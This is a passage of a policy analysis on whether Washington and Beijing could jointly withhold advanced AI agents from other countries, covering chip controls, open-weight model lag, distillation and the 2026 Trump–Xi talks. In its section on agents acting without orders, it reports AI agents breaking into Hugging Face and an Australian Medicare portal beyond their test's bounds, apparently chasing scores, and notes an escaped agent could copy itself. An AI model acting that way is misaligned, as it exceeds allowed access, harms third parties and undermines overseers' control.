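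The concentrated supply of chips makes it more practical to deny AI agents to other countries, but it also makes an arrangement between the holders less stable. The Soviet Union made its own plutonium, whereas the United States could slow China's programme by stopping chip sales. Beijing would probably want a guaranteed supply before it agreed to join, or time to build its own chip industry. A guaranteed supply would reduce the American lead, and a Chinese industry would create another source of chips, which China could use to arm its clients.

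### Models that anyone can copy

Chip controls work best before anyone has trained the model. A trained model is a file, and its owner can publish it, lose it to a thief or unintentionally let another company train a model to imitate it.

Publication is the largest problem. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of about three months in October 2025, and by four months in May 2026 on its index of general capability. The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones that developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that open models could look worse than they are because some hosting companies run them badly.

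Hacking ability is a better guide to danger than general capability. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models on hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, against older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI concluded that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

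AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer tests of that kind, and the simulated network had no defenders. It also warns that its finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months on hacking.

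With a lag this size, denial would be close to useless if publication continued. Even if the holders inspected every data centre in Brazil, a Brazilian group could still download an agent about half a year behind the best, and it wouldn't need many chips to run it. An attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $46 in computing with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the older American models. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

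The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes its model permanently loses this control, because users can keep their own copies and remove the safeguards. The holders would therefore have to stop publication before models became dangerous.

Chinese firms would bear most of the burden if AI companies had to stop publishing model weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judges that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. 80,000 Hours notes that most leading Chinese companies publish their best models, which has made them popular around the world, but that China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. If the Chinese companies stopped publishing, they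 would lose their main advantage over richer American rivals. American companies would have to stop too, including OpenAI, which published an open-weight model in August 2025.

China might still agree. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) suggests that misuse could do enough harm to force even China to publish less. But it also explains why a country that can't close the gap might instead spread cheap models widely to win customers and allies. By that reasoning, Beijing would be more willing to deny agents to others once it had caught up, as the parity view predicts.

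Even if developers stopped publishing, others could still imitate their models. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, defines *distillation* as prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. Anthropic reported that three Chinese firms had used over 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to do this. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that distillation gets around companies' protections against model theft, because the imitator doesn't need the model file. Other developers can then learn from the imitation.

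American companies have begun to hide their models' reasoning. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. The companies can't hide everything, because a customer who uses a model to write software sees the code and many of the steps the model took. Two powers that sold AI services to outsiders while withholding agents would face the same difficulty, since a capable enough service would give its customers material for training an agent.

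Copying can help keep relations between the holders stable. In proposing a joint laboratory, Goldstein and Salib argued that a holder that pulled ahead could restore equality by sending the other a copy. But the leader would have to want equality, and the ability to copy gives it no reason to.

### A frontier that keeps moving

Two nuclear powers with a thousand warheads each can leave their arsenals alone for years and remain roughly equal, but AI powers would have to stay level while both were improving their agents.

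Epoch AI finds that American companies have developed every leading model since 2023. CAISI compares the United States and China using its own tests, some of them private. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports a much smaller gap, measured differently.

| Source | Comparison | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, models from 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
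| CAISI | General capability, DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General capability, GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| China Daily | Performance, October 2026 | About 3 per cent |

Washington and Beijing could honestly disagree about whether they were equals in AI, because the gap between their models depends on the test. In CAISI's tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions and the American model Mythos Preview scored 92.9. On a test of building attacks from known software flaws, they scored 21.4 and 57.2. Scores bunch together on a test that most models have nearly mastered and spread out on a harder one. An estimate that puts the gap at 3 per cent and one that puts it at seven months can therefore both be accurate.

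Some American analysts also think China has caught up. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute drew this conclusion from Kimi K3, a Chinese model that ranked just behind the newest American ones in July 2026, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. A joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it well behind those models at hacking. It never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, objects that both CAISI and Epoch AI test models with simple tools instead of the software their developers trained them to use. That could distort the measured gap, but the distortion would have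 to be very large if the Chinese and American models were in fact equal.

The gap between American and Chinese models may be about to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that it could reach nine months because of export controls and efforts to prevent distillation. ChinaTalk puts the gap between released models at six to seven months, but adds about two more because American companies often wait months to release their best models.

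China stays this close partly by building on American work. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the American advantage in computing power should alone produce a lead of about thirteen months, and that distillation closes about half of it. Chinese companies also save money by using methods and training data that American companies have already tested. Followers can catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

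This puts the two kinds of stability in conflict. To keep agents from outsiders, American companies would have to limit who could use their best models and disclose less about how they worked. China would then find it harder to keep up, and could fall from seven months behind to thirteen. Washington could prevent this by giving China what it withheld from everyone else, but that would be a far more generous policy than tolerating a rival that catches up by itself.

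In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of China influences the debate more than measurements do. If she is right, a larger American lead wouldn't make Washington more willing to share.

A gap of seven months would be more dangerous if AI systems were speeding up AI research, and there is some evidence that they have begun to. This research is mostly software work, and Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80 per cent of the code it adopted in May. The jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in April is also what one would expect early in an acceleration.

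The overall trend looks steadier. Chinese models in 2026 were about as far behind the leader as they had been on average since 2023, whereas the leader should be pulling away if AI research were strongly speeding itself up. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. Writing code faster may not help much if researchers have to wait for chips to test it, and each further gain in capability needs a multiple of the computing power used for the last one.

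This evidence is reassuring about the past but inconclusive, because it covers only released models, and a company could use an unreleased one to speed up its research for months. Distillation could also hide an acceleration by helping followers keep pace with the leader. Scher and colleagues cite forecasts for the automation of AI research that range from 2028 to 2033. Two holders signing an agreement now would have to plan for a sudden lead within the first few years, and even the fear of one could cause a holder to defect.

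### Companies that own the agents

Unlike nuclear weapons, which all belong to governments, the most advanced AI models belong to companies. Shares in Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes GLM-5.2, trade in Hong Kong. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models to customers around the world. Before the US or Chinese government could promise to deny agents to outsiders, it would have to control companies that make money by supplying those outsiders.

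The companies already take some steps to deny others their technology. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Fudan University, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information in early 2026 to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. This shows that rival companies can cooperate to protect a lead, but they are protecting it from China. If the United States and China held advanced agents jointly, Washington would have to tell the companies to stop treating China as an outsider. Some would object on principle. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in developing AI and that America should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. It also has a commercial interest in that lead.

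There are still only a few companies at the frontier, and a government could license them or take them over. Their employees would be harder to control, because ideas spread when researchers talk to one another or change jobs, and the two countries' research communities overlap. Qian reports that people of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Beijing and Washington would each worry about what these researchers might tell the other, and an outsider with money could try to hire them. The outsider might not need many, since DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

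Private ownership would also make it harder to assign blame. Suppose that a Chinese company sold an agent to a customer in Pakistan through a subsidiary. Beijing might have ordered the sale, ignored it or known nothing about it. Washington could reasonably assume that Beijing had decided to hand over a warhead, but it would need evidence of what officials knew about the sale of an agent. Beijing would have the same difficulty if an American company supplied Japan. A government that wanted to arm a client state could do so through a company and then blame the company.

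### Agents that act without orders

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability and had not told them to attack anyone outside the test. METR, a research organisation that investigated the incident, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. In June, an AI agent had also intruded into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

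The delay in tracing the Hugging Face attack is especially worrying for two holders. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If an American official had asked OpenAI during the week after the attack ended, it could have honestly but mistakenly denied responsibility. If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would have had little reason to believe that denial.

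The Australian case involved a different kind of target, a government health system, where an intruder could be looking for personal records that a foreign intelligence service would value. If one holder's agent entered a portal like this in a country allied with the other holder, that holder might see the intrusion as espionage or the start of an attack on its alliance.

If AI agents often caused attacks by accident, an attack would be poor evidence of bad intentions. In an example with invented numbers, one holder thinks there is a 10 per cent chance in any year that the other is secretly defecting, and a defector's agents would carry out a visible attack in half of the years in which it defected. If an honest holder's agents caused a similar attack only once in a hundred years, the first holder should raise its estimate to about 85 per cent after an attack. If honest accidents happened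 once in five years, it should raise its estimate only to about 22 per cent. In that second case, a holder that punished every attack would usually punish an innocent partner, but one that forgave every attack would let a defector pass off its breaches as accidents.

The repeated game shows what punishing accidents would do to the arrangement. Take the basic version, with no chance of a decisive advantage, and let *e* be the chance in each round that an accident looks like defection and ends the arrangement. Compared with the 1 point a round that each holder gets after a collapse, enforcing is worth 2 extra points in every round that the arrangement lasts, or 2/(1−δ(1−e)) in total, and cheating is worth 4 extra points once. Enforcing is at least as good as cheating when

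δ ≥ 0.5/(1−e).

If *e* is one in five, the discount factor has to be at least about 0.63 instead of 0.5, so patient holders would still prefer to enforce. But the arrangement would last only five rounds on average, even if neither side ever cheated. If accidents that holders could mistake for defection happened only once in fifty rounds, it would last fifty rounds on average.

The holders could make their arrangement last longer by agreeing to investigate incidents before retaliating, and the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 might help. But they would have to share computer logs, which could expose how their agents worked. The risk of incidents also supports denying agents to others, since fewer owners would probably mean fewer accidents to explain. However, an escaped agent could copy itself onto an outsider's computers, spreading the technology without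 any government's decision to share it.

### Where agents might be easier to deny

A bomb from 1960 could still destroy a city, but an AI agent from 2026 may be of little use in 2029 against newer agents and better-protected computers. The holders of advanced agents might therefore succeed by keeping outsiders a few years behind, whereas the nuclear powers had to keep other countries from building even a simple bomb.

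AISI calls the lag of open-weight models a preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best systems can fix weaknesses before others can exploit them. The benefit depends on patches reaching users quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox patches into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A head start would help even less against a new biological weapon, because governments can't protect people from it with a software update.

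Holders can also lend an agent in a way they could not lend a bomb. An outsider could use an agent running on a holder's computers, while the holder watched what it did and cut off access if necessary. Many governments might accept this instead of having their own agent. The other holder would have to agree that lending an agent was not the same as arming a client state. Reaching that agreement would revive the NPT negotiators' argument about who controlled the American bombs in West Germany.

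### What the outsiders could do

Middle powers are already looking for ways to depend less on the two leaders. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies: specialising in one part of the AI supply chain, aligning with one of the two powers, sharing resources with other countries, and hedging by using systems from several sources. Each could make a condominium harder to enforce, even though none is a plan to build forbidden agents.

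A country that built its own AI systems for peaceful reasons would acquire most of what it needed to build agents, much as a civil nuclear programme can bring a country closer to a bomb. France already has an AI company, Mistral, that publishes its models. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped developing more advanced AI but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. In a condominium, the holders would keep advancing, but outsiders could still reach the capabilities that had first alarmed the holders within about the same time.

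Countries that could not train an agent alone might do it together. Suppose that an agent takes 100 units of computing power to train and that ten middle powers have 15 units each. Any seven could pool enough, so the holders would need to win over or coerce at least four to make a joint project impossible. If better algorithms halved the requirement every year, any four countries could build an agent after one year, any two after two years, and each by itself after three. The holders would then have to restrain seven countries, then nine, then all ten. These numbers are also invented, and the holders could slow the process by limiting chip sales. But the example shows how the number of likely spoilers could grow from a few to many, and Coe and Vaynman expect collusion to fail when there are many.

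Middle powers would normally find it easiest to align with one great power. AI Frontiers argues that if both great powers locked up their best models, middle powers would need a patron, and would have to make themselves indispensable to it and prove that they could guard its technology. But in a condominium, the patron would have promised not to supply agents at all, so it would have to offer something else, such as protection or cheaper services. Allies that had hoped for full access might see the arrangement as a betrayal.

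Countries outside the arrangement could also play one holder against the other, as India did with its nuclear suppliers. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", which have enough skill and freedom to deal with both powers. They delay commitments to keep their access to each side's technology, and align with one power on some matters without joining its bloc. A swing state could tell Washington that it would accept inspections only in return for more advanced chips, then ask Beijing for a better offer. Each holder would fear losing the country to the other, so both might offer more than they would if they bargained together.

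Tran also describes a more helpful role for these countries. When two great powers can't verify each other's AI, a capable state that deals with both could certify systems or interpret one side's rules for the other. For example, Singapore might inspect a data centre that neither power would open to its rival. This could improve internal stability, but the inspectors would still learn secrets, and each holder would worry about whom they might tell.

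The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea may have the most leverage of any outsiders because of their place in the chip supply chain. The superpowers of the 1960s did not need West Germany's permission to build their own bombs. But two powers that held AI agents would be asking the countries that help supply chips, their scarcest input, to help enforce a rule that excluded those same countries. The suppliers could demand major concessions in return.

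## What Washington and Beijing agreed and disputed in 2026

President Trump and President Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. They agreed to warn each other about accidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. They did not agree to deny AI agents to anyone else. The United States tightened its controls on advanced chips in the same months, but it aimed the new rule at China, which would have to be its partner in any joint control of AI agents.

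### The talks that lapsed

The two governments had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier talks on climate had done, whereas the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing AI's risks.

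In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached before the new talks. The Geneva channel did not continue after the American presidency changed hands, which is a bad sign for an arrangement that would have to last through many elections.

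### Beijing and the non-state actors

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, soon after Anthropic's Mythos model exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software. American officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt the financial system, Lawder reported for Reuters on 14 May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep such groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Semafor quoted him as saying the aim was "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".

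This is probably the closest either government came in public to proposing joint denial, but it falls short. Either government could keep AI from terrorists and still supply its allies, and Bessent's wording would allow that.

Beijing also didn't repeat his account. On 19 May the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. In remarks posted on gov.cn, he spoke of improving AI governance and making AI serve human progress, but did not mention non-state actors. The two governments' lists of results from the September summit don't mention them either. Beijing may well share the aim, since it would have its own reasons to fear such groups, but it hasn't promised to help enforce it.

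Bessent told CNBC that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and then "roll those out to the world". He did not describe the protocol as a joint product either. He said keeping the American lead was vital, and he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead.

Chinese commentators gave the opposite account. Asia Times (2026) reports their view that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. Each account flatters the side that gives it, and neither describes the two countries as equals, which on the parity view they must be before they can cooperate seriously.

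The partnerships also show that both countries are competing to supply AI to the rest of the world, which Chinese companies do partly by publishing open-weight models. The summit documents do not distinguish AI that the two countries may sell from agents that they must withhold, whereas the nuclear suppliers' rules distinguished reactors from enrichment plants.

Opinion in Washington on the talks did not divide neatly by party. Semafor found that James Lankford, a Republican senator, supported them, while Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, thought they would probably lead to theft of American technology. The White House had recently accused Chinese entities of such theft on an "industrial scale", according to Malay Mail (2026).

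### Washington and the incident channel

Expectations for the September talks were low. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the negotiators might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two countries' teams discussed AI during trade consultations just before the summit. On the day he met Xi, Trump wrote that "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, would be a big topic but he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" (The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026)).

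The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. It adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

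The White House account, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), describes the same dialogue and channel but says that the two presidents agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Chinese list still uses "AI". The difference could affect when officials use the channel, because a "super intelligence incident" sounds much rarer than an "AI incident", which might be almost any failure. They will need a shared definition to know which incidents to report.

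Both lists contained a joint position against Iran acquiring nuclear weapons. In the American text, Iran can never have one, while in the Chinese text, Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one. Just over two weeks earlier, China had voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council. The two governments could presumably agree on a similar sentence about denying AI agents to other countries without either intending to enforce it.

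### What the channel would have to do

The summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside systems without orders, showed why the two governments might want such a channel. Triolo told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that they would be likely to use it if an agent entered websites in either country without authorisation. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports.

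Other experts told VOA where they would set the threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks. She said both presidents should hear quickly about either kind if it affected the command of nuclear weapons.

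The repeated game gives a rough idea of how much the channel might help. With a one-in-five chance of a fatal misunderstanding in each round, the arrangement lasted five rounds on average. If a channel cleared up four out of five such misunderstandings, the chance would fall to one in 25 and the average would rise to 25 rounds. These numbers are invented. They also assume that each side believes what the other reports, though a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident.

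The computer logs that would make a report believable are also sensitive. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but that whether it lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The two governments had still not settled the details when their presidents met again in November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

Bessent described a slightly wider purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release and keeps human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Besides improving safety, shared tests could give Washington and Beijing a common measure of the gap between their models, which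 they now measure in different ways. Two holders trying to stay level would need a measure that both accepted.

### A chip rule aimed at the would-be partner

On 16 November, three days before the next summit, the US Commerce Department released a rule on *remote access*, which means renting computing power from chips in someone else's data centre. American rules already restricted exports of certain advanced chips to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that it had been less clear whether those companies could rent the same chips in a third country.

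Under the new rule, a supplier needs an American licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across linked sites, or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

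A Chinese company could still do useful work below the limit. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, a plausible rate for an H100, 750 of them would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the point at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban a training run. Training a model with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 used would take about five months. The rule therefore makes it much harder to rent enough computing power for a leading model, but it would not stop an outsider from training an older kind.

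Much of the burden falls on third countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will also need licences, although recipients with American headquarters can report monthly instead. Data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that if a data centre's operator won't disclose enough about who owns its customers, the exporter must resolve this before shipping. Washington may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to the United States.

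Jointly denying AI agents to other countries would need much the same system as American controls: worldwide reach, checks on who is using the chips, and penalties for countries that ignore violations. But Washington runs those controls alone and puts China on a list with Russia, Iran and North Korea. To use them for joint control with Beijing, Washington would have to take China off that list and share decisions about who stayed on it. Until then, Beijing has more reason to help other countries evade the controls than to help enforce them.

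The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that the American government was divided over issuing the rule. By this account, the Treasury helped write the rule while its secretary, Bessent, was promoting the AI dialogue. He might see no contradiction, since he has said that the American lead brought China to the table.

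China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, but the Shenzhen meeting went ahead. The two sides can evidently talk about accidents without settling their dispute over chips, but they would probably have to settle it to share control of AI agents.

The United States also denies China only some advanced chips. In May, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second-best chip, which was still the most advanced chip China could license in November. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own chip supply, though he thought they were many years behind. If he is right about the orders, China is already preparing to do without American permission.

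### Shenzhen and human control

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency's account, carried by Global Times. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of super intelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called the technology almost completely good but said it had some bad elements and needed watching.

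Trump's words make a treaty open to all countries, or an international inspectorate, look very unlikely while he is president. They don't necessarily rule out a private deal with one rival, since that would be the opposite of globalist. Xi's call for coordination is just as hard to interpret, because he did not say what the two governments would coordinate on besides reducing risk.

Bessent announced the main AI result the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. If so, this goes well beyond the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent's wording leaves the scope unclear. In the same sentence, he said that humans would always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI would not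 be autonomous for "major military actions". The second version would leave many smaller decisions to machines.

VOA found that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

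Even a clear rule might not change much in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He warned that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Humans would then still be involved, but they would mostly approve what the machine recommended.

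The understanding also covers only how the two militaries use AI. Either country could keep to it and still build stronger agents in secret or give agents to an ally. Bessent said that it would not affect competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

### How near the two governments came

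| Measure | What it does | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel, September | Warns the other side of accidents | Both governments |
| Planned military memorandum, September | Improves communication in a crisis | Both governments |
| Human role in military decisions, November | Restrains both militaries | Bessent; China's account is more general |
| Protocol on non-state actors, May | Denies powerful models to criminals and terrorists | Bessent |
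| Rule on rented computing power, November | Denies computing power to China and other restricted countries | The United States alone; China objects |

The measures both governments confirmed would mainly help them avoid a war neither wanted. They require much less than joint denial would, because a government can report an accident without denying anything to an ally or showing its rival what its agents can do.

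Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two governments can agree on. According to VOA, he reasons that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each has something to lose by slowing down. He still thinks talks could help the two governments understand the dangers and build some confidence. The Shenzhen meeting fits his view fairly well, since it added only an unwritten understanding that Beijing has not described in the same terms.

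Chinese officials put more weight on the principle behind the talks. In September the presidents agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that fairness includes not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage" and that reciprocity means neither country stands above the other, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*. If Washington accepted his reading, the two presidents would have promised not to pursue a decisive advantage, but Bessent's insistence on keeping the lead suggests that Washington doesn't accept it. The negotiators of the NPT also relied on a word, "control", that each side could read in its own way, but they had at least established which weapons were in dispute.

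The talks also depend heavily on the two presidents. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University, told Global Times that the Republicans' losses in November's midterm elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. Some Democrats want to go much further than an incident channel. After the elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

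Trump and Xi expect to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade looks likely to be their most urgent business. They have yet to complete tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.
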